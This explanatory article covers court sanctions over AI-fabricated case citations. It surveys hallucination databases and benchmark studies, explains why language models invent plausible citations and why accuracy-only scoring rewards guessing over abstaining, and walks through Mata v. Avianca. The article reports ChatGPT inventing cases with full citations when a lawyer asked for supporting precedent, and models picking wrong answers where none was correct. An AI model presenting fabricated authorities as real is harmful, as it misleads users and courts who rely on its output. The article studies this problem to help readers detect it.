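# Why domain knowledge still matters when AI gives plausible but wrong answers: court sanctions over fabricated citations

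## Case citations, invented ones, and how often they reach courts

A fabricated citation is a reference in a court filing to a judicial decision that does not exist, or a reference that combines the name of one case with the details of another. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce such references in correct legal form, and since 2023 lawyers and members of the public have been submitting them to courts. Researchers call this kind of model error hallucination, meaning plausible AI output that is false or that the source it names does not support. Judges have responded with sanctions, which are penalties for misconduct in a case, such as a fine, payment of the other side's costs or removal of a document from the record. The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in June 2023.

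AI models can give plausible but wrong answers in any field that requires expertise, but these errors are unusually easy to see in court. Bad advice about a boiler or a tax form usually leaves no public record, but when a court filing cites an invented case, the opposing side has a reason to look it up, and a judge who discovers it will often write a ruling about it.

### Precedent and the parts of a citation

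In common-law countries such as the United States, England, Canada and Australia, judges' earlier decisions are part of the law. For example, a treaty may give an injured passenger two years to sue an airline without specifying whether the airline's bankruptcy pauses that deadline. The first court to face the question has to answer it, and later courts look to that answer. The decision is binding precedent for lower courts in the same hierarchy, which means they must follow it. The federal trial court in Manhattan must follow the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from New York, Connecticut and Vermont. A ruling from the federal appeals court in Atlanta, or from another trial judge on the Manhattan court, may persuade a Manhattan judge but is not binding.

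A lawyer arguing a point of law therefore looks for decisions that support it, preferably binding ones, and cites each in a form that lets the reader find it. The sanctions ruling in *Mata* has this citation:

*Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443 (S.D.N.Y. 2023)

| Part | Here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Mata v. Avianca, Inc. | A person named Mata sued the airline Avianca |
| Volume | 678 | Volume 678 of the series that follows |
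| Reporter | F. Supp. 3d | *Federal Supplement*, third series, which prints rulings of federal trial courts |
| Page | 443 | The ruling begins on this page |
| Court | S.D.N.Y. | The federal trial court for the Southern District of New York |
| Year | 2023 | The year of the ruling |

A reporter is a published series of court decisions. Lawyers often add a pincite, the exact page or paragraph meant to support the statement. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc.*, 168 F.4th 231, 233 (5th Cir. 2026), the decision starts on page 231 and the pincite is page 233.

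To someone who knows the conventions, a citation also shows which judges must follow the decision. "5th Cir." means that the decision binds federal trial judges in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi but none in New York. "F. Supp. 3d" means that the decision came from a trial court and binds no other judge. Such knowledge of a subject's content, sources and conventions is domain knowledge. It has limits here, because a citation can be correct in form even when the case is invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such incidents, *AI Hallucination Cases*. One entry concerns a lawyer who failed to find a supporting precedent, asked ChatGPT for one, and cited the result to the Second Circuit as *Matter of Bourguignon*, 114 A.D.3d 947 (3d Dep't 2014). The case does not exist, although "A.D.3d" refers to a real reporter for New York's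 intermediate appeals court, and the Third Department is a real division of that court.

### Where decisions are kept, and who reads a filing

Most lawyers now look up decisions in Westlaw or Lexis rather than in printed volumes. These subscription databases provide the text of each case along with a citator, an index of later decisions that cite the case, with warnings if a court has overturned or weakened it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), by June 2026 the Lexis citator listed 289 decisions by other courts citing *Mata*, and Westlaw's listed 265.

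Even these databases briefly carried the full text of one of the invented decisions in *Mata*, with the citations inside it turned into links, because the judge had attached it to the ruling as an exhibit. Within days, both services replaced the text with an image. Both now place a notice above any ruling that discusses unverifiable citations.

People without a subscription can use CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. Its Citation Lookup finds the case behind a citation, if there is one. A version for software developers checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million citations, as Hicks explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Neither tool can determine whether a real case supports the point it is cited for. A person has to read the decision to catch a misrepresented authority, which is a real decision cited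 for something it does not say.

Court offices generally accept filings without examining the legal argument, so the first person to check a citation is usually the opposing lawyer, followed by the judge and the judge's law clerks. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) likewise reports that opposing lawyers often point out the invented cases and that judges sometimes discover them. When the opponent has no lawyer and is self-represented ("pro se" in American courts), the first person to read the citation may have no legal training.

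### How many cases there are

While discussing the limits of language models, Charlotin realized that little data on hallucinations existed, and began the database in April 2025. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches, and automated extraction and tagging.

Charlotin's total has more than tripled in eleven months. According to Bloomberg Government, it was about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them written that year. Charlotin's own page showed 1,455 on May 17, 2026. In October, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reported 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. Robert gave the newest figure, 2,334, on November 23.

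Yearly counts by type of filer are easiest to follow for the United States, which supplies more than half the entries. Langham took the totals below, and the breakdown by filer for 2025 and 2026, from the database on July 27, 2026, for *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026). The breakdown for 2023 and 2024 comes from Charlotin's individual entries, and for 2024 it covers only rulings up to October 30.

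| Year of ruling | US total | Self-represented | Lawyers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 1 expert witness |
| 2024 | 37 | 16 (to Oct. 30) | 10 (to Oct. 30) | 1 expert witness (to Oct. 30) |
| 2025 | 524 | 308 | 208 | 4 judges, 4 expert witnesses |
| 2026, to July 27 | 668 | 405 | 256 | 4 judges, 2 expert witnesses |

(The 2026 groups add up to one fewer than the total, perhaps because the database lists a prosecutor separately from other lawyers.) The number of entries rose sharply, but the mix of people hardly changed, with lawyers accounting for between 36% and 40% of the entries in every row. Hicks puts the worldwide number of decisions involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

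That division is less clear than it looks in the table. Charlotin classes Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, as a self-represented litigant. Cohen, by then disbarred, had obtained three fake cases from Google's chatbot Bard and passed them to a practicing attorney, who put them in the filing. A self-represented appellant in Missouri had hired an online consultant, purportedly an attorney, to write a brief cheaply. At least 22 of its 24 citations were invented. Catherine Harber, who appealed against a British tax penalty without a lawyer, said that nine nonexistent tribunal decisions had come from "a friend in a solicitor's office."

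### What the database includes and leaves out

Charlotin counts court decisions, or more loosely matters, so the 22 citations in Missouri count once, as does a brief with a single bad reference. To include a decision, Charlotin requires that a court found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use remained an allegation and calls this "a judgment call on my part."

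In an older copy of the database, Charlotin marks the AI tool as "Implied" in 44 of the fifty rulings dated January 9 to 23, 2026, and names a specific product in three. In most entries, then, AI use is inferred, typically from the errors themselves. The inference is usually reasonable, since people seldom invent case law by hand, but it can be doubtful. Charlotin includes, for example, a 2024 case in which Spain's Constitutional Court reprimanded a lawyer over 19 nonexistent judgments without deciding whether AI, a disorganized database or plain invention had produced them.

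The database also includes false quotations, unreliable expert reports, and a Dutch tax appeal that relied on ChatGPT's list of cars comparable to a Ferrari, so its total is higher than the number of filings that cite invented cases. By Demir's count, in 933 of the 2,203 matters, or 42%, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Many filings contain both this error and invented cases.

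The omissions matter more. An error is listed only if somebody noticed it, the court thought it worth mentioning, and Charlotin or a correspondent came across the ruling. UNC Law Library notes that the legal databases' own lists also show only the instances in which someone got caught and the court reported it. According to the same source, at the start of June 2026 Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had attached its warning to 889 and Westlaw to 797. Both publishers have full-time editors, yet each had flagged fewer rulings than one academic had found, though their criteria may differ.

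State courts are probably the largest gap in the American figures. About 720 of those 1,058 cases were federal and 340 were from state courts, yet, as Hicks notes, the vast majority of American cases begin in state courts. Federal filings are collected in one electronic system, PACER, while state filings are not. Coverage is even thinner outside the United States. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate, looser list that includes suspected as well as confirmed cases. It reached 100 cases in October 2026, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

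Charlotin also developed PelAIkan, an automated reference checker that the database page advertises, inviting readers to ask for a demonstration. Someone who sells a checker gains from a high case count. The database includes a Kansas case from January 2026 based on PelAIkan's findings. The court had not established whether a self-represented plaintiff's brief contained any hallucinations, but PelAIkan found at least two. But Charlotin publishes the data for download and plays down the number of cases, telling Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

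### Why the count is not an error rate

The database can't give a rate of hallucinations because it has no denominator. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023 and reports one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. But the 40 million include disputes in which nobody used AI and disputes that ended before anyone wrote a legal argument. The relevant denominator would be the number of filings prepared with AI, which nobody knows.

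The number of invented citations reaching courts has almost certainly grown. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a Stanford finding that more than a third of the year's civil suits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil filings and found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widespread to 16.94% afterwards. Complaints the study flagged as AI-drafted also contained more citations than the rest. More AI-written filings, each with more citations, would increase the number of invented citations even if the models had not become any worse.

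Experiments can measure error rates directly, and the rates they produce are far higher than Clio's one in 41,000. Demir cites a test in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Clio's figure is lower because it includes lawsuits in which nobody used an AI model, and it leaves out errors that users caught before filing or that nobody has noticed yet. We can't tell from the count how much each of these contributes to the gap.

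The same caution applies now that the count seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth by late November. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and may well be right, but recent quarters are always the least complete. Subtracting the 2026 rulings from October's total leaves 939 from earlier years, yet the whole database held only about 712 in late December 2025. Some 200 older rulings must have been added since, and later additions will probably raise the 2026 counts too. Demir also reports that invented citations did not consistently become rarer across eight generations of ChatGPT models. The newest model Demir names, GPT-5.1, dates from late 2025, so the finding does not rule out an improvement since then.

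### Knowledge or checking

People without lawyers make up about 60% of the American entries but, on Cohen-Sasson's figures, only about 17% of federal civil plaintiffs. A gap that wide suggests that legal training, or something that comes with it, protects against the error. The two groups do not match exactly, since the entries include defendants and state cases, and self-represented people may use AI more. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) collects rulings in which judges said that these litigants lack access to commercial databases and often do not know that an AI model can make up a case. For example, the tribunal accepted that Harber did not know that the nine decisions were fake or how to check them.

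Lawyers account for close to two in five of Charlotin's American entries. They know what a citation is for and how to look one up, and many pay for research tools. In one entry, a 2024 Massachusetts wrongful-death case, a supervising attorney reviewed four memoranda for style and grammar and signed them without looking up the cases, three of which did not exist. Unlike Harber, who would have needed help to check, the attorney could have done so in minutes. This raises the question of whether fabricated citations reach courts because people lack legal knowledge, fail to check, or both.

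## How a language model produces a citation that looks real

A language model writes a citation the same way it writes any other text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, based on the user's prompt and what it has already written. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. No step in this process looks up a case unless the developer has connected a search tool.

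### From prompt to page number

One question in *Mata* was whether an airline's bankruptcy pauses the two-year deadline for suing it. One of the cases ChatGPT supplied as authority, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a full citation, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), but does not exist. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the calculations behind that answer, but we can see roughly how the model produced the citation by looking at its parts.

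In legal briefs, a case name often follows a statement of law, so a model is likely to write a case name after one. If the brief is about a passenger suing an airline, the likely name is a surname, "v." and an airline, because such cases are named after the two parties. After the name, a citation gives a volume number, "F.3d" (the series that prints federal appeals decisions), a page, and a court and year in parentheses. A model can even learn to match the volume to the year, because F.3d volumes from 2019 have numbers in the 900s.

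The page number doesn't follow a rule, so nothing about the names Varghese and China Southern makes page 1339 more likely than page 1127. For a real case, the model can get the page right only if training has stored the link between that name and that number. An invented case has no such link, but the model still assigns a probability to every digit, so it produces a page number anyway. The reader sees that number in a citation where every part that does follow a rule looks right.

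*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific mechanism. It reduces the model to a single attention head, the component that weighs earlier words when predicting the next one, and represents four kinds of content as short vectors: case facts, correct law, the unsettled question and fabrication. In a simulation of a *Mata*-style prompt, the output repeats the facts twice and gives six pieces of correct law before it starts fabricating. Because Restrepo and colleagues chose the vectors themselves, and a real model has many layers and heads, the simulation illustrates how a sound draft could suddenly turn false but doesn't show that ChatGPT works that way. It still gives lawyers a reason not to spot-check the first paragraphs of a draft and trust the rest.

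### Facts without a pattern

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave an early statistical explanation in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), where references to nonexistent articles are the first example. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it. Their argument compares writing with sorting. Take a large pile of plausible statements, half of them true and half false, and try to tell which are which. Any language model can do this sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and one can label a statement "valid" whenever its probability exceeds a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

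error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to false ones, which is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. The term δ measures how far off the model's probabilities are at the threshold, and ordinary training tends to keep it small. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors.

Sorting is easy where there is a pattern to learn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, contrasts spelling, which follows consistent rules, with a pet's birthday, which a computer could not predict from any number of pet photographs. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The argument is that, after this stage, the share of birthday-like facts the model gets wrong should be at least roughly the share that appeared exactly once in the training text. If 20% of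 birthdays appear once, the model is expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

A case citation contains both kinds of fact. Its form follows rules, as spelling does, but the link between a case's name and its page number is arbitrary, like a birthday. The birthday comparison is imperfect, though. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede that publications are usually mentioned many times, in places such as web pages and résumés. Few should therefore appear only once in the training data, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest the cause may be that the network stores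 titles less reliably than a database would. Court decisions probably suffer from both rarity and unreliable storage. Hundreds of later rulings cite *Mata*, but many routine trial rulings are never cited in a later decision.

Models store a good deal of case law. Demir showed models a bare citation and five possible holdings (a holding is the point of law that a court decided). The strongest models picked the right one about three times in four, compared with one in five by chance. Producing the citation is much harder. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) turned 1,000 American court opinions into research questions and asked 21 models without search to name the cases that the court had cited. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. A real and relevant case counted as wrong if the court had not cited it, so the score does not imply a fabrication rate of 93%. Together,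 the results suggest that a model may recognize a citation it could not produce.

### Why models guess

A model could answer that it does not know. Developers train models further after pretraining, often to reduce hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Only one of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers choose among models partly by these scores, so they tend to favor the ones that guess.

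The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score of answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

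| Required confidence (*t*) | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 10% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 |

For someone about to sign a court filing, the bottom row is probably the most realistic.

Two models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never abstained. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the other 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model would score −4.

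In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring method could determine if a fix for hallucination is accepted or rejected. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The fix had each model answer every question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. It reduced errors for all four models, but it also lowered their accuracy. GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the fix. But when each wrong answer carried a one-point penalty, the fix raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

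This is good evidence about the incentives, but it does not measure how many invented case citations they cause. All four models without the fix were still overconfident when the questions stated penalties of 3 or 9 points. They scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Legal prompts give a similar result. Chen and colleagues added an instruction telling three small open models not to guess at citations and to say when they could not verify one. Llama-3.1-8B then declined 37% of the time, Qwen3-14B 30%, and Mistral-7B less than 2%. None of them produced noticeably more correct citations. A user who types "do not make up cases" may therefore get fewer invented ones, but the instruction cannot supply information that the model never stored.

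### When the right case is missing

Demir tested directly whether a model would abstain, using multiple-choice questions built from American court opinions. Each question shows a passage in which a judge cites a case, with the judge's description of the holding removed. The model has to pick the missing holding from a list that includes "none of these." In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the right answer.

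The six generative models, which write text, still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate, at 38%, followed by GPT-6 Luna at 67%, Claude Haiku 5.5 at 81% and the older GPT-4o-mini, the highest, at 86%. When the correct holding was on the list, each model wrongly chose "none of these" less than 8% of the time.

Demir also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in only 30% of the 1,670 questions, but it also rejected 26% of the lists that contained the right answer. Using two models together worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions. But the share of questions sent to a person for review even though the correct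 holding was listed rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

These figures probably overstate the problem for the best current models, because Demir used mostly small, cheap ones at their lowest reasoning settings. The task is also artificial, since a researcher using a chatbot does not give it a list of holdings. But it imitates a common situation in legal work, in which a lawyer with a weak argument asks for a supporting case and the useful answer is that none exists.

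### How often models invent citations

The most direct measurements for American case law come from *Who Checks the Citations?* by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson. They compared eight models, each of which was the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They gave every model the same 92 prompts for legal documents, modeled on filings in which courts had found invented citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener and Westlaw.

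Their count of fabricated citations includes those whose case name and reference don't match. For example, one model cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, but that reference belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* They did not count misrepresented authorities, so the share of unreliable citations must be higher than the rates below.

About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The more citations a document has, the more likely it is to contain a fabricated one. If each citation independently has the same chance *r* of being fabricated, a brief with 20 citations has a 1 − (1 − *r*)^20 chance of containing at least one fabrication.

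| Model | Fabricated citations | Expected number in a brief with 20 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 5 | over 99% |
| Best GPT-4o release, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 0.25 | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 1.3 | 74% |

So even a model that gets almost 99 citations in 100 right would put at least one bad citation in more than one brief in five if nobody checked. This assumes that errors occur independently, which is certainly too simple. If they did, a brief like the one in Missouri, with at least 22 invented citations out of 24, would turn up less than once in a billion, even at GPT-3.5's error rate. Fabrications evidently cluster, presumably because some questions have little real legal authority behind them. For a given average rate, clustering means that fewer briefs contain fabrications, but those that do contain more of them.

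The newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less well known. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times in later decisions, while the median for GPT-4o models was as low as 105. Obscure cases are harder to check, and Kalai's argument suggests that they should also be harder to recall. Yet a GPT-4o model had the lowest fabrication rate, so obscurity alone cannot explain the differences between models.

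### Models released since

Results from late 2026 are much better, at least for statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models questions from decided Thai cases and checked whether each section of law they cited from memory existed. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections without inventing any. Gemini 4 Argon invented one in 3,692 and Claude Fable 5.2 one in 4,940. At Fable 5.2's rate, a document with 20 citations would have about a 0.4% chance of containing an invented one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of theirs. But several small open models invented more than a fifth of the sections they cited, and the worst, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, invented 53%.

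These rates are not a reliable guide to American case law. The sections of a statute run in sequence, so a wrong number will often still lead to a real section, but in a case citation the name, volume and page all have to match. The newest model tested in *Who Checks the Citations?* is GPT-5.1, and the newest in *LegalCiteBench* are of similar age, so neither measures how often Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 would invent an American case.

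Citing a section that exists is also easier than citing the right one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the sections each model cited from memory with those the court had relied on, using a score that reaches 1 only if the two lists match exactly. The best model scored 0.60. Some of the extra sections were relevant law that the court had not needed, but the score still leaves room for many errors.

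Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a larger gap with somewhat older models. When their 15 models cited legal provisions without using search, only about half of the citations were correct. The rest gave the wrong provision or one that doesn't exist. Models whose answers seemed more relevant to the question tended to be less accurate. This is a problem for readers without legal training, who can judge whether an answer addresses the question but not whether it gets the law right.

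### What searching changes

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model searches a document collection before writing its answer. The software adds the retrieved passages to the prompt, so the model can copy the name, volume and page of a case instead of recalling them. This removes the main cause of invented citations if the search takes place and the model uses the results.

The search may still miss the most important decision, or find one that uses the same words about a different issue. A later court may have overturned a decision it finds. The model may also misstate what a real decision says.

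Magesh and colleagues ran the best-known test of such tools and found the error rates of 17% to 33% that Demir cites. Those rates cover incorrect answers generally, not only invented cases. The products tested included Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, and vendors had advertised some as free of hallucinations. The study first appeared in 2024, so it describes products that are more than two years old.

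*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026. Practicing attorneys wrote 413 questions about American law and listed the points a correct answer must contain. The models could search the web and CourtListener and read whole decisions. An answer passed only if it contained every required point and all its links led to the authorities claimed. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct. Without the search tools, its score fell to 8.7%, and the average for all 13 models dropped by 22.5 percentage points.

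The 42.9% reflects a much stricter standard than the one in Magesh's test, so it does not mean that legal AI has become worse since then. The same model scored 85% with partial credit. Another AI model did the grading, though on a sample it agreed with the majority of three attorneys about as often as the attorneys agreed with one another.

A model with a search tool does not always use it. In *NitiBench+*, the 13 proprietary models invented almost no sections once they could search, but Qwen3-8B never called the same tool and invented 19% of the sections it cited. More searching also did not guarantee better work. In *Legal Research Bench*, Kimi K2.6 made 112 tool calls per question and got 15.5% fully right, while Opus 4.8 made 29 calls per question. Knowing that a product "searches case law" is therefore not enough to tell whether a given answer rests on a decision the model retrieved.

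Bad sources alone explain only a small part of the failures Drozdov and colleagues recorded. In 4.3% of runs, the answer contained every required point and failed only because a link was invalid or led to something other than the authority claimed. In 29.5% of runs, the model missed at least one of the points the attorneys had rated most important, such as the central legal conclusion. A reader can find a bad link by clicking on it, but has to know or research the law to notice a missing point.

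## Mata v. Avianca: reading a fake decision with and without knowledge of the field

A metal serving cart hit Roberto Mata's left knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York on August 27, 2019. The Montreal Convention, the treaty governing airline liability on international flights, gives an injured passenger two years to sue, while New York law gives three years for an ordinary negligence claim.

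Mata sued in a New York state court in July 2020, well inside both limits. But Avianca had filed for bankruptcy that May, which triggered an automatic stay halting lawsuits against it. After the airline emerged from bankruptcy, the two sides agreed to drop the suit because it had begun during the stay. Mata filed a new one on February 2, 2022, within New York's three-year limit but five months past the convention's two-year limit. Avianca moved the case to federal court in Manhattan, as defendants may when a claim falls under a treaty. On January 13, 2023, it asked the judge, P. Kevin Castel, to dismiss the claim as late.

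Mata's claim could survive if the stay had paused, or "tolled," the two-year clock, but existing law was against him. In *Ireland v. AMR Corporation et al* (2014), a judge in the Eastern District of New York had rejected the same argument and dismissed a late claim against American Airlines. Castel later ruled the same way on Mata's claim. According to Lexplug's case summary, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, he treated the two-year limit as a strict condition of suing that a bankruptcy stay does not pause. Mata's lawyer was therefore looking for a precedent that probably did not exist.

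### From the filing to the penalty

That lawyer was Steven Schwartz of the New York firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman. He was not admitted to practice in the federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the papers while Schwartz kept doing the work. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) reconstructed what happened next from their sworn statements and a hearing on June 8, 2023.

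The firm's research service, Fastcase, gave it only limited access to federal cases. A partner blamed a billing error, according to journalist Matthew Russell Lee's live notes of the hearing in *Lawyer Suing Avianca Used ChatGPT Which Invented 6 Cases*. Schwartz then tried ChatGPT for the first time. His first prompt told it to "argue that" the airline's bankruptcy tolled the time limit. The answer supported this position without citing a case, but added that the question depended on the law of the country where the passenger sued. That remark alone would have bothered an aviation lawyer, because courts have generally held that the convention is meant to make the time limit uniform across countries. Schwartz then asked for "case law in support," "specific holdings" and "more cases," and ChatGPT produced them.

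LoDuca filed the ten-page brief on March 1, declaring under penalty of perjury that it was true. On March 15, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases and the few they found did not support Mata's points. They listed seven missing decisions by name, in quotation marks. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither withdrew the brief.

Castel also looked for the cases and could not find several of them. On April 11 and 12, he ordered LoDuca to file copies. LoDuca got an extra week by writing that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. LoDuca's *Response in Opposition to Motion* (2023), filed on April 25, included copies or excerpts of all but one of the decisions. Schwartz had compiled them, and LoDuca described them as "only what is made available by online database." Avianca's lawyers wrote the next day that Westlaw did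 not have the two supposed federal appeals decisions and that their docket numbers led to other cases.

On May 4, Judge Castel wrote in his *Order to Show Cause* (2023) that six of the decisions appeared to be bogus and told LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned. Neither lawyer told the court that the six cases had come from ChatGPT until Schwartz did so in his *Affidavit* (2023) on May 25.

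Castel ruled on June 22. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, which requires more than carelessness, and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and the firm jointly. They also had to send the ruling to Mata and to every judge named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done after Avianca's reply or after his April orders. The size of the penalty is therefore weak evidence of how he would have treated the original mistake alone.

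### The passage in the March brief

When Schwartz wrote the brief, he had only the excerpts that ChatGPT had given him. Anyone reading the brief in March could judge the *Varghese* decision only by the long quotation in LoDuca's *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023). That quotation reads well. In it, the supposed court states the passengers' argument, agrees with it, cites the section of the Bankruptcy Code that creates the stay, and refers to an earlier decision on the Warsaw Convention, the treaty that the Montreal Convention replaced. A careful reader with no legal training would have had little reason to doubt it.

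A lawyer used to federal courts could have found several faults. The brief also quotes the earlier decision, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, supposedly from the same court, the Eleventh Circuit. In that quotation, the judges write "we have held" and then cite a Second Circuit case and a Fifth Circuit case, although an appeals court uses those words for its own decisions. If the Second Circuit case, *Miller v. United Airlines*, had been real, it would have been binding in Manhattan, and a federal litigator would have opened the argument with it. Schwartz left it at the end of a quotation from a court in Atlanta, whose rulings did not bind Castel. The *Varghese* passage also describes Congress as enacting the Montreal Convention, although in the United States the president ratifies treaties with the consent of the Senate.

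Aviation lawyers had more clues. They would know the name *Zicherman* from *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, a real case that the Supreme Court decided in 1996. It came from the Second Circuit and concerned which losses a dead passenger's relatives could recover. In the invented version, Korean Air goes bankrupt in December 1998 and the plaintiffs first sue three years later. The *Varghese* passage also attributes a statement about the purpose of the Montreal Convention to the Supreme Court's decision in *El Al v. Tseng*. But the Court decided *Tseng* in January 1999, and countries did not sign the convention until that May.

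The faults in the bankruptcy law are harder to see. Neither quotation mentions section 108(c) of the Bankruptcy Code, which deals with deadlines for suing a debtor and is the first place a bankruptcy lawyer would look. The dates in the invented *Zicherman* are also barely possible. The plaintiffs sue on December 17, 2001, within three years of the accident, so it cannot have happened before December 17, 1998. But the stay covers only claims that someone could have brought before Korean Air files its bankruptcy petition on December 23, 1998, so the accident must have happened in the six days before the petition.

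Avianca's lawyers noticed the problem without this close reading. "It seemed clear when we didn't recognize any of the cases," one of them, Bart Banino, told CBS News, that "something was amiss" (*A lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a court filing*). They guessed that a chatbot was involved. Banino's firm specialized in aviation law (Above the Law, 2023). To a general litigator, an unfamiliar case is normal, since nobody knows more than a small fraction of the law. But Banino's firm had just asked a court to dismiss a claim under this time limit. A 2019 appeals decision that contradicted *Ireland* would have been the main obstacle to that request, and aviation lawyers would have been discussing it for years.

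Knowledge of the field made the firm's lawyers suspicious, but they searched for the decision rather than rely on memory, which gave them evidence they could put before a judge. *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), quotes at length from their March 15 reply. In it, the lawyers said they had looked for *Varghese* by name and by citation, and then for the quoted words, and had found nothing like them.

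### The six-page copy

The copy of *Varghese* that the court received in April was much worse than the quotation, and an attentive reader could see its flaws without legal training. The fake decision opens with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese, but the plaintiff soon becomes Anish Varghese, whom the airline kept off an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. The text abruptly brings up arbitration, leaves quotation marks unclosed, and stops without a conclusion. At the hearing, Castel read some of it aloud and asked Schwartz, "Can we agree that's legal gibberish?"

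The other copies had similar faults. *Petersen v. Iran Air*, supposedly from the federal trial court in the District of Columbia, appears to confuse the District with the state of Washington and cites itself as precedent.

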